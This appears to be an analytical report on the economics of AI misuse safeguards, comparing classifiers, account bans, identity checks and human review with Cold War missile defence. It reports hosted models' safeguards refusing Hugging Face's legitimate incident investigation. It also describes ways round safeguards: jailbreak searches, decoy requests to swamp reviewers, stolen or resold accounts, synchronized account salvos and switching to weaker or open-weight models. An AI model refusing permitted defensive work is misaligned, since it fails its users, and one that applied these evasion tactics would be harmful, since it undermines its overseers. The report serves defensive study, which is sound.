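In January 2026 Anthropic described a series of replacements for its earlier pair of classifiers. The first was a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless until one knows the question. It needed about 50 percent more computing than the pair. Anthropic then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it, which checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth. This reduces the computing per request to 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43 percent, of what the large classifier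 would use if it checked everything. Newer models and other efficiencies saved more.

The small classifier can err toward flagging too much, because a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check, which the user never notices. RUSI uses similar reasoning when it advises NATO to keep expensive interceptors for the missiles that require them.

Red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions in detail. The table counts "high-risk" jailbreaks, which got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

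| System | Computing cost (original pair = 1) | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 1 | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 1.5 | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage system | about 0.3 | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 |

The two-stage system was about as hard to break as the exchange classifier and used less than a fifth of the computing power. This comparison is rough because it rests on so few jailbreaks (two and five). At 5 cents a query, 114,000 queries would cost an attacker $5,700. Red-teamers reported spending an average of 33 hours on each high-risk jailbreak of the two-stage system, which adds $3,300 at $100 an hour.

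None of those jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. However, experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

For its final version, Anthropic replaced the first stage with a probe, a simple statistical test on the model's internal activity. The model already computes this activity to write its answer, so the probe needs almost no extra computing. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The two stages together need less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing. If the original 23 percent also applied to the pair in these tests, the final system would add a little under 1 percent to the computing needed to run the model.

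This version was also the hardest to break. In more than 1,700 hours, no red-teamer found a jailbreak that got highly detailed answers to all eight questions. At $100 an hour, that much testing would cost $170,000, not counting the engineers' salaries and the prizes for successful testers.

### The cost of refusing legitimate requests

Anthropic tested the final version on real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05 percent of requests, so it would have blocked 500 in every million, compared with the 3,800 that the 2025 classifiers stopped. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the number of false positives is probably a little lower.

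These rates are so low partly because the classifiers look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people have a reason to ask about. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because defenders and attackers work with the same material.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July 2026 after an AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the log to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the providers could not tell launching an attack from responding to one.

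Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers, and it did in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while its own investigation was blocked. It advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. A small company without the hardware or staff to run its own model would probably have lost more time.

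FAR.AI's ranking doesn't measure how often models refuse harmless requests, because its test used only harmful ones. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests.

### The cost-exchange ratio of a filter

For a filter, the cost-exchange ratio depends on which of the defender's costs one includes.

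The calculation below uses round numbers. It assumes that an attacker finds a universal jailbreak after 10,000 queries at 5 cents each, or $500 in total. Serving a query also costs the developer 5 cents, and the filter adds 1 percent to that. One request in 10,000 comes from an attacker. The filter wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of requests, and each mistake costs the user $1 in lost time. Training and testing an improved classifier costs $200,000. The filter's added cost and error rate are close to those of Anthropic's latest system, and the other numbers are guesses.

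| Defender's cost | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the attacker's queries | $500 | $5 | 100 |
| Checking everyone's queries, plus false positives | $500 | $100,000 | 0.005 |
| An improvement that closes one jailbreak | $500 | $200,000 | 0.0025 |
| An improvement that closes 1,000 jailbreaks | $500,000 | $200,000 | 2.5 |

The first row counts only the attack itself. The attacker pays $500 to send 10,000 queries, and the developer pays $5 to check them. Even with the 23 percent overhead of 2025, the checks would cost $115 and the ratio would be 4.3. An attacker therefore can't ruin the developer simply by sending more queries, whereas the Soviet Union might have ruined the United States by sending more warheads at Zeus. Someone with a free or stolen account spends nothing on queries, so the ratio falls to zero, but the developer still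 loses little on each attempt.

In the second row, the defender pays to check everyone. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, the filter must check 100 million requests to catch 10,000 from the attacker. The checks cost $50,000, and 50,000 false positives cost users another $50,000. The ratio would reach 1 if attackers made 2 percent of all requests. With the overhead and refusal rate of 2025, the total would have been $1.53 million and the ratio about 0.0003.

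That looks bad for the defender, but attackers can do little to make it worse. If they sent twice as many queries, the $100,000 bill would hardly change. A low ratio in the second row may be a reason not to run a filter at all if the harm it prevents is small, but it does not mean that the attacker would win a spending race.

The second row is also very sensitive to the cost of a false positive. Most false positives probably waste only a minute or two of the user's time, but a refusal during a break-in could be expensive. If one in a thousand cost $10,000, the average cost would rise from $1 to about $11 and the ratio would fall to about 0.0008.

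The third row is the closest to the Zeus calculation, because it compares the cost of the next jailbreak with the cost of closing it. At 0.0025, the ratio is worse than any calculated for Zeus. But a Zeus battery could protect only one area, whereas a better classifier protects the model against everyone who uses it and may block many related jailbreaks at once. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. If attackers would otherwise have spent $500 on finding each of 1,000 separate jailbreaks, the same improvement has a ratio of 2.5, and it breaks even at 400 jailbreaks.

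The break-even number assumes that attackers search separately. If one attacker finds a jailbreak and a thousand others copy it, they have spent $500 in total, and the ratio is back at 0.0025. Closing the jailbreak may still be worthwhile, because the ratio leaves out the harm that the thousand copies would have done.

An improvement can also make the next jailbreak more expensive to find. If it raised the attacker's search cost from $500 to $14,200, and closing the next jailbreak cost the developer another $200,000, the ratio would be 0.07, about 28 times better than before. The developer would still spend more than the attacker, but many attackers who could afford $500 could not afford $14,200.

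If an improvement makes the classifier stricter, it keeps adding costs after its release. Suppose the model handles 100 million requests a month and the share wrongly blocked rises by 0.01 percentage points. That adds 10,000 false positives and $10,000 in lost time every month. After 20 months, users would have lost as much as the developer spent on the improvement, which would halve its cost-exchange ratio.

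## Does a high volume of attempts overwhelm the defender or expose the attacker?

A high volume of attempts can do either. It puts little strain on an automatic filter, but it can overwhelm the people who follow up on what the filter flags. It also leaves a record, and a developer that can tie many attempts to one person can ban that person early. The outcome depends heavily on how easily an attacker can get another account.

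### What can run out

Automatic screening needs more computing as traffic grows, but it can't run out the way a stock of interceptors can. It is also hard to saturate, because the best filters need little computing compared with the model. A flood of requests big enough to overload the filter would normally overload the model first, and then no request, harmful or harmless, would get an answer. Developers can guard against floods with rate limits, which cap how many requests an account may send in a given period.

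Staff time is limited. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators follow up a detection by reviewing the activity, identifying who is behind it if the evidence allows, banning the accounts and using the findings to strengthen the safeguards. For the year to March 2026, Anthropic had enough detail on 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity to assess the attackers' techniques thoroughly. In the second half of 2025 alone, it banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Most of those bans probably needed no investigation, but automatic enforcement clearly handles far more accounts than human investigators do. OpenAI (2025) disrupted and reported just over 40 networks of abusive accounts in 20 months, about two a month.

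Repairs take staff time too. Engineers have to find out why a request got through, train a correction and check how many legitimate requests the correction blocks.

### Reviewing a day's flags

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor flags 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. That makes 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the flags are correct. Fifty reviewers who each check 200 flags a day could handle nearly all of them.

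Harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to 1, so even with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the number of reviewers needed depends almost entirely on false positives. Halving that rate would halve the staff, whereas catching 99 percent of malicious requests instead of 95 would add only four flags a day.

A reviewer who handles 200 flags in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which is enough to dismiss an obvious mistake but not to investigate a serious case. If a reviewer costs $300 a day, the team of 50 costs $15,000 a day, or about a seventh of a cent per request.

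Now an attacker adds 90,000 decoys, harmless requests deliberately written to be borderline, and the monitor flags them all.

| | Ordinary day | Day with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 10,095 | 100,095 |
| Share of flags that are malicious | 0.94% | 0.095% |
| Reviewers needed to check every flag | about 50 | about 500 |
| Malicious requests that 50 reviewers would see | 94 | 9 or 10 |

The last row assumes that the reviewers choose flags at random. The decoys add less than 1 percent to the day's traffic, so they barely increase the load on the filter and the model, but they cause the reviewers to miss nine in ten of the malicious requests they would otherwise have seen. At 5 cents each, the decoys cost the attacker $4,500 a day. Hiring another 450 reviewers would cost the developer $135,000 a day, which gives a cost-exchange ratio of 0.03. Only the cluster-warhead attack on Zeus, at the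 Minuteman price, was worse for the defender.

These decoy requests have an advantage over the heavy decoys that worried Zeus's designers, which took up payload that could have carried a warhead. A decoy request costs no more than a real one and doesn't take the place of one.

The decoys also have a weakness, because every request comes from an account. If the 90,000 decoys come from 300 accounts, reviewers can read ten flags from each account, suspend it and set aside its other flags. They would read 3,000 flags, which is a day's work for 15 people. To make every decoy need its own review, the attacker would have to open nearly 90,000 accounts. At $20 an account, this would cost $1.8 million and reverse the cost-exchange ratio.

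Reviewers can also start with the flags the monitor rates most suspicious instead of choosing at random. A decoy mild enough to pass for an honest question should then rank below a real attempt, while a decoy that looks as bad as a real attempt gives the developer grounds for a ban. The developer can also retrain the monitor to recognise a batch of decoys. If the harm is slow to develop, reviewers can clear a backlog the next day.

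Real customers' requests hide an attack better than decoys do, and the customers also bring in revenue. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network of resold accounts whose operators mixed suspicious traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to detect.

### What repeated attempts cost the attacker

If an attempt costs 5 cents and succeeds 1 percent of the time, the attacker needs 100 attempts per success on average and pays $5. Suppose the monitor flags 90 percent of attempts and the developer closes an account after three flags. The 100 attempts then produce 90 flags, and the attacker loses 30 accounts. At $20 an account, the price of a success rises from $5 to $605.

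In general, the average cost of a success is

*c*/*p* + *fA*/(*kp*)

where *c* is the cost of an attempt, *p* its chance of success, *f* the share of attempts the monitor flags, *A* the price of an account and *k* the number of flags that closes it. In the example, losing accounts adds $6 to the price of each 5-cent attempt. A search of 10,000 queries, which would otherwise cost $500, now costs $60,500. If the developer must spend $200,000 to close the jailbreak that the search turns up, its cost-exchange ratio improves from 0.0025 to 0.3.

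The monitor achieves this without blocking anything more. Its effect depends on three things that an attacker can try to change.

The cost of a success depends partly on how often the monitor flags an attempt. If the attacker finds a way of asking that is flagged only 10 percent of the time, a success costs about $72. The cost also depends on how quickly the developer acts. If it takes a day to close an account and the attacker can make 100 attempts in that time, one $20 account is enough for an average of one success, and the total is $25. Rate limits help by restricting how many attempts an attacker can make before the ban.

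The third is the price of an account, which varies widely between countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* tracks what vendors charge to pass the text-message check that many websites require for new users. The average price over the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo identification. These prices cover social media, shopping and other platforms, so they are only a rough guide to the price of an AI account.

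The table puts several prices into the formula and keeps the other numbers from the example.

| Account | Price | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen, with the owner paying for the queries | $0 | $0 |
| Opened with a US phone number | $0.26 | $12.80 |
| Opened with a Japanese phone number | $4.93 | $152.90 |
| Original example | $20 | $605 |
| Opened with another person's verified identity | $30 | $905 |

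The $30 is a guess based on black-market iris scans, which sold for less than $30 according to Qian (2026), *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. The first row leaves out the work of stealing the account, but thieves do this in bulk. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, examined a single release of stolen data from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of valid login tokens for technology and AI services. One victim received a bill for $25,000, and another organisation received one for nearly $1 million.

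Many attackers would not need to open or steal accounts themselves. Kirk found resellers offering AI access at 70 to 90 percent below the official price, using stolen accounts and free credits meant for new customers. A buyer might pay half a cent for a 5-cent query, and the reseller bears the loss when the developer closes an account.

However, this gives resellers a reason to avoid such customers. Even if accounts cost only 26 cents each, each malicious attempt in the example costs the reseller about 8 cents in lost accounts, or 16 times what the customer paid for it. The reseller would do well to drop the customer responsible, but it may not know which one that is when hundreds of customers share a pool of accounts.

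### Networks of fraudulent accounts

The best evidence on volume comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and it accuses Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities on a large scale. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions.

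Distillation differs from most misuse because a typical request is harmless on its own, so a misuse filter often has nothing to block. But distillation needs an enormous number of answers, so if high volume exposes attackers, it should do so in this case.

A high volume of attempts exposed the attackers in a case Anthropic reported in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The prompts were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced some of them to individual researchers. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

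The copying continued after it was exposed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for three laboratories. When Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first of Alibaba's two main pools, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

The report also gives enough detail to estimate how hard each laboratory worked its accounts.

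| Laboratory | Period measured | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | about 770,000 | 273 | about 280 |
| Alibaba | busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |

A rate limit would not have stopped Moonshot, whose accounts averaged six exchanges a day, fewer than many ordinary users make. Even Alibaba's average was one exchange every 100 seconds, a pace a programmer's AI agent could easily match. The volume was conspicuous only to someone who could see that the accounts were connected. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them, instead of banning each one separately.

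Investigators sometimes need outside help to see a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an inquiry into fraudsters in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that some attackers use different AI models at different points in their work, so each developer may see only part of the operation.

A single blocked request can also expose a network. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated because it was worried by the subject and a link to a military institute. It found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude.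 Anthropic banned the associated accounts and told other AI companies and the authorities, but the operator was back within days.

### Bans and identity checks

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The figure doubled to 1.45 million in the second half, and the company's July 2026 update gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a day, so software must make most of the decisions. Reviewing that many bans by hand would take 315 people, each handling 200 a day.

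It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the defence is improving. Anthropic may be detecting more abuse, or attackers may be opening more accounts because they expect to lose them. A network that opens 20,000 accounts and loses them all adds 20,000 to the count, even if its customers have access every day.

Bans have false positives too. In the first half of 2026, 398,000 people appealed and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is about one appeal in ten, but only 0.4 percent of all bans. The true share of mistakes could be higher, since some people who lost an account unfairly won't have appealed. The appeals came in at about 2,200 a day, and checking them properly adds to the work of a limited staff.

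Identity checks are meant to make a ban apply to a person instead of an account. Since April 2026, Anthropic has required some users to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. It rejects photocopies, digital IDs and student cards. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents. Signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can trigger a check, and anyone who fails it loses the account. Most legitimate users never have to show ID because the checks are selective.

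Qian doubts that this will stop determined users. Phone checks created a market in phone numbers, and she expects face checks to create one in identities, with agents recruiting people in poor countries to pass the checks. When a developer bans a reseller's accounts, suppliers can replace them within hours. She also argues that Anthropic and the White House misread the resale market by treating it as a tool of a few laboratories, when most of its customers are students, hobbyists and programmers who want a better model at a lower price.

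If Qian is right, high volume exposes the reseller more reliably than a dangerous customer. Someone seeking help with a weapon could be one of hundreds of people using the same account, and the developer would see only the reseller's address. Identity checks can still be worthwhile if they raise the price of an account from 26 cents to $30, which in the earlier example makes a success about seventy times as expensive. Kirk says his employer, Okta, has not yet seen sign-up fraud involving passkeys, which replace passwords with a credential that is hard to share or create in bulk. Okta sells identity software, so it has an interest in recommending passkeys.

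### Catching someone who needs many answers

ARI says that security works by making attacks difficult, expensive or risky, and notes that layers of filters do little to make them risky. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, relies mainly on the risk to attackers. It accepts that clever users will sometimes get past any model's refusals, and proposes catching them before they learn enough to do serious harm.

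The proposal for preventing biological weapons misuse would first remove data on subjects such as virology from the main model's training. A separate model would have this knowledge, and customers would have to show a passport or similar document to use it. They might pay five times the normal price, to help cover the cost of monitoring them.

Several different AI monitors would then rate every exchange. Some might see only the question, some only the answer, and others a paraphrase, so a trick that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. Biologists would read the most suspicious exchanges, along with a few chosen at random. The developer would permanently ban anyone they caught seeking a weapon and refer them to the FBI. It would also ban people for trying to jailbreak the model, which would prevent them from practising.

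Redwood Research assumes that building a weapon would take at least 100 answers, and that the experts can read 0.1 percent of exchanges. If this gives each harmful query a 5 percent chance of detection, the chance of catching the user within 100 queries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. The same formula gives an attacker's chance of getting through at least once in repeated attempts, but here it is the defender who needs only one success.

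The same reasoning makes the earlier decoys much less useful to an attacker who needs many answers. Flooding the reviewers with decoys cuts a malicious request's chance of review from about 94 percent to 9.5 percent. That greatly helps an attacker who needs one answer, but one who needs 100 answers through the same account still has a better than 99.99 percent chance of being noticed if reviewers choose flags at random.

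The staffing looks affordable. A biology model with a million queries a day would produce 1,000 exchanges a day for experts to read. If each expert reads 50 a day and costs $1,000 a day, the work takes 20 experts and adds 2 cents to the cost of each query. Raising the price of a query from the normal 5 cents to 25 would cover that added cost ten times over.

But the 99.4 percent figure depends on several assumptions. If 10 good answers were enough, the chance of catching the user would be only 40 percent. Redwood Research thinks a few answers probably wouldn't help much with a weapon, but acknowledges that its conclusion could depend on this.

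Detections also have to be independent. Suppose that half the attackers know how to evade the monitors every time, and that the rest have a 10 percent chance of detection on each query. The average is still 5 percent, but the developer can catch at most half of the attackers, however many queries they make. Variation between attackers therefore makes a monitor less safe, whereas variation between requests made a filter safer against someone who kept repeating a failed request.

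The assumption that a ban removes the attacker is the one most at odds with the events of 2026. At a 5 percent detection rate, 100 queries produce five detections on average. If each detection costs the attacker a $30 account in someone else's name, the 100 answers cost $150 in accounts, and the five referrals to the FBI lead first to strangers. In September 2026 Anthropic nevertheless reached a similar conclusion to Redwood Research's, that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Vetting a few thousand scientists and their institutions is much easier than checking every customer's identity.

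A large number of attackers would also cause trouble. If 200 people tried independently, each with a 0.6 percent chance of succeeding, there would be a 70 percent chance that at least one did. For this case, Redwood Research suggests requiring the developer to shut the model down or make detection much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into weapons attempts that used the model.

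Cybercrime needs different treatment because developers can't easily remove hacking skills from a model that people use for programming. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so the main danger is that AI makes their labour cheaper. Because this harm is cumulative, the developer can tolerate more leaks. Redwood Research estimates that keeping the damage below $100 million might mean preventing more than 100,000 criminal queries from succeeding, which implies about $1,000 of damage per query. Cheap monitors would check everything, and people might read the most suspicious 0.01 percent. If the estimated damage rose too high, the developer could require identification from everyone.

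### Which side learns faster?

Attackers learn from refusals. Anthropic reports that one laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked. At 5 cents each, those tests would have cost about $600.

AI can also automate the learning. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware, and to rebuild the malware until they didn't. Anthropic says this has shifted the burden back onto defenders, who used to force attackers into slow and expensive redesigns. The group was testing against security products, though, so it didn't lose an account each time it failed.

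A developer sees everyone's attempts, while an attacker sees only their own and whatever others share. But the developer has to find those attempts among millions of ordinary requests, and the attacker knows straight away whether an attempt worked.

The developer can limit what attackers learn by choosing when to respond. Blocking a request shows the attacker at once that the attempt failed. If the developer silently flags it instead, the attacker learns nothing from the flag, and investigators can trace the rest of the network before banning it. In the meantime, though, the attacker gets an answer. That may be acceptable for a fraudster's fortieth email, but not for a step in making a weapon. Redwood Research suggests blocking more requests than people can review, and accepts that this gives attackers some chance to experiment.

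The outcome depends on how long each side takes to respond. If an attacker takes *D* days to find a jailbreak, the developer takes *L* days to close it, and the attacker then starts again, the attacker has a working jailbreak for a fraction *L*/(*L* + *D*) of the time. If finding one takes two days and closing it takes 14, that fraction is 88 percent. Closing it in one day reduces the figure to 33 percent. If bans and better filters also lengthen the search to 20 days, it falls to 5 percent.

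Attackers have been quicker to replace accounts and change targets. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some operators prepare for bans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group whose plans for Facebook included backup accounts and ways to stop the platform from linking them.

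Developers have done better when they limited what each account could yield. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, and a later safeguard restricts a common technique for extracting the original reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. The report came almost eight months after Anthropic's February disclosure, and Alibaba made its 151 million exchanges in between. Cuts of that size would have left Alibaba with 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges, and the higher figure is nearly the February total for three laboratories.

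A missile salvo gives the defender no such chance to learn. If a Zeus battery had failed in the first minute, the city it protected would have been destroyed before anyone could improve the defence. But American planners expected to identify an attacker with little trouble, which made the threat of retaliation credible. An AI developer often doesn't know who is behind an account, but it can usually improve its defences after a failure.

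An attacker could try to imitate a salvo by preparing thousands of accounts and using them all within a few minutes. Bans and human review would come too late, so only the automatic filter could stop the attempts. With 26-cent accounts, 10,000 attempts from 10,000 accounts would cost about $3,100. If the filter let through one attempt in 10,000, the attacker would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

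The attacker would have to write every request beforehand, without learning from any refusals. Opening so many accounts might also give the plan away. Kirk describes a month in which an AI video service received more than 105,000 sign-up attempts from only 251 internet addresses, an average of over 400 each. And if the salvo failed, the developer would have all 10,000 requests on record and could train its filter on them before the next salvo.

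## Can attackers go round the filter, and would other defences do more?

A defence that is hard to saturate can still fail if attackers can go round it. An enemy facing Zeus could explode its warheads outside the defended area and let the wind carry radioactive fallout in. Someone blocked by one AI company can use another company's model, or download one. In both cases the defender could also spend money on protection that works however the attack comes.

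### Fallout and shelters

A nuclear weapon that explodes at ground level throws up radioactive dust, which can drift for hundreds of miles before it settles. WSEG calculated that this fallout alone could cause almost all the deaths from such explosions among people without shelters.

WSEG's analysts imagined a perfect defence that prevented every explosion within 75 nautical miles of a typical city. They assumed an attack of 2,000 megatons spread at random over the United States, which would resemble an attack aimed mainly at military bases. The defence would reduce deaths from 53 percent of the city's people to 38 percent, all killed by weapons that exploded farther away. More than 70 percent of the deaths expected without the defence would therefore still occur.

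An enemy that wanted to kill civilians could exploit this. In WSEG's example, 1,000 megatons delivered at only two points could spread lethal fallout across the heartland of the Northeast. Batteries covering the whole region might not prevent it, because the enemy could concentrate its missiles on those two points.

A fallout shelter's thick walls and roof absorb most of the radiation while people wait inside for the danger to fade. WSEG studied a fairly elaborate programme costing about $300 per person. The shelters themselves would cut radiation by a factor of 5,000, but WSEG assumed a factor of only 33 because people would have to come out. Even so, the shelters would do as much good as making the attack 6.5 times smaller.

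A National Security Council memorandum of July 1960 reproduced WSEG's estimates of deaths across the whole country, in millions.

| Protection | 1,000 megatons | 2,000 megatons | 5,000 megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 97 | 162 |
| Perfect interceptors, no shelters | 32 | 68 | 126 |
| Shelters, no interceptors | 7 | 14 | 45 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 25 |

In the 2,000-megaton attack, perfect interceptors save 29 million people and shelters save 83 million. McNamara later estimated that $2 billion spent on shelters would save 48.5 million lives, at about $40 each, while an $18 billion missile defence would save 27.8 million, at about $700 each. On his figures, shelters would save roughly sixteen times as many lives per dollar.

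The comparison is much closer on WSEG's figures. At $300 a person, the $14.6 billion that the Army wanted for 120 Zeus batteries would have sheltered about 49 million people. In the 2,000-megaton attack, those shelters would have saved some 22 million lives, fewer than perfect interceptors would have. McNamara must have had a far cheaper shelter programme in mind. WSEG's judgement that shelters were the better buy depended on Zeus being far from perfect, which WSEG had good reason to expect because one missile with a cluster warhead could overwhelm a battery. An attacker cannot saturate shelters by sending more missiles at once, and shelters protect people wherever the weapons explode.

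Shelters had limits too. WSEG found that, in a direct attack by a missile with a cluster warhead, they were the more efficient way to save people only in cities of up to about 600,000, unless fallout was also drifting in from other targets. Shelters did not protect factories, and WSEG did not study how many survivors would later die of disease or hunger.

WSEG concluded that if the government put Zeus around cities, it should build shelters as well, and McNamara said he would never recommend a missile defence without them. The table supports this. Perfect interceptors reduce deaths in the 2,000-megaton attack by 30 percent without shelters and 71 percent with them. This is probably because shelters protect people from most of the distant fallout, so a larger share of the remaining deaths come from nearby explosions, which interceptors can prevent. But the number of people interceptors save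 falls from 29 million to 10 million when there are shelters.

### The cheapest way round a filter

A misuse filter covers only the models that its developer runs. An attacker who can't get past it has at least three alternatives: a company with weaker safeguards, access bought from a reseller, or an open-weight model. The attacker will normally choose whichever is cheapest, so the cost of completing a task is

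min(*a*₁/*q*₁ + *s*₁, *a*₂/*q*₂ + *s*₂, …)

with one term for each route. Here *a* is the price of an attempt, *q* is the chance that the model completes the task, and *s* is what it costs to get past the safeguards.

Suppose someone wants an AI agent to carry out one hacking task. The numbers below are illustrative, but FAR.AI found differences of this size between providers' safeguards. The resale price assumes an 80 percent discount, in the middle of the range Kirk reported.

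| Route | Price per attempt | Chance of completing the task | Cost of getting past safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model, own account | $15 | 75% | $14,000 | $14,020 |
| Strongest model, resold access | $3 | 75% | $2,800 | $2,804 |
| Weaker provider | $10 | 50% | $300 | $320 |
| Open-weight model | $6 | 10% | $0 | $60 |

If the strongest model had no filter, the attacker would use it and pay $20. The filter raises the cost of using that model to $14,020, but the attacker pays only $60 by switching to the open-weight model, which is good enough if they can afford ten tries. Making the filter ten times harder to beat would not raise the attacker's cost.

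Resold access is cheaper than an attacker's own account, but it does not avoid the filter, since the developer's classifiers still read every request.

The result changes if the task is too hard for the open-weight model. If that model succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, each success would cost $6,000, and the attacker would use the weaker provider instead, at $320 per success. The attacker's cost would then depend on the weaker provider's safeguards, so improving those would do more good than improving safeguards at the company with the best filter.

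The cheapest option also changes if the attacker has many tasks, because one jailbreak may work for all of them. The open-weight model is cheapest for up to seven tasks. For eight to 156 tasks, paying $300 once to get past the weaker provider's safeguards is cheapest. Beyond that, resold access to the strongest model is cheapest, provided the jailbreak keeps working. A strong filter therefore matters more against a busy criminal group than against someone with a single target.

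For easier tasks, a filter may not raise the attacker's cost at all. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. A task cost $15.17 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. With Opus 4.5 a task cost $12.50, against $0.28 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use advertised prices, and running an open-weight model oneself may cost a different amount. But at these prices, an attacker choosing on price alone would have picked the open-weight model even if Claude had no safeguards.

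Diverting attackers to downloaded models has a drawback. A developer can ban someone who misuses a hosted model, or report them to the police, but it can't see what people do with a downloaded one. WSEG noticed a comparable side effect in plans to put Zeus around military bases. If the enemy sent more missiles to make up for those it expected to lose, more fallout would reach the population than if the bases had been undefended.

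### How far behind are open-weight models?

How much a filter protects depends on what the best unfiltered model can't yet do. AISI measured this for hacking in mid-2026, using 70 short tasks testing particular skills and a set of longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag behind hosted models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

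AISI thought its methods slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it had not tried to maximise their performance. But two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI could not say whether open-weight models would match those gains as quickly. The gap also varies by task. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was competitive with the leading hosted models on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

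The most recent measurements cover general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match scores that hosted models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail hosted ones by about 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is close to the four months that the research group Epoch AI found. The report converts this lag into the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the work would take a person. That length has been doubling every 5.5 months for hosted models, so a lead of 4.4 months lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If the best hosted model completes half of all 12-hour tasks,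 the best open-weight model completes half of those that take about seven hours. If hacking follows the same pattern, the filters on the strongest models withhold help mainly with the longest jobs, and only for a few months.

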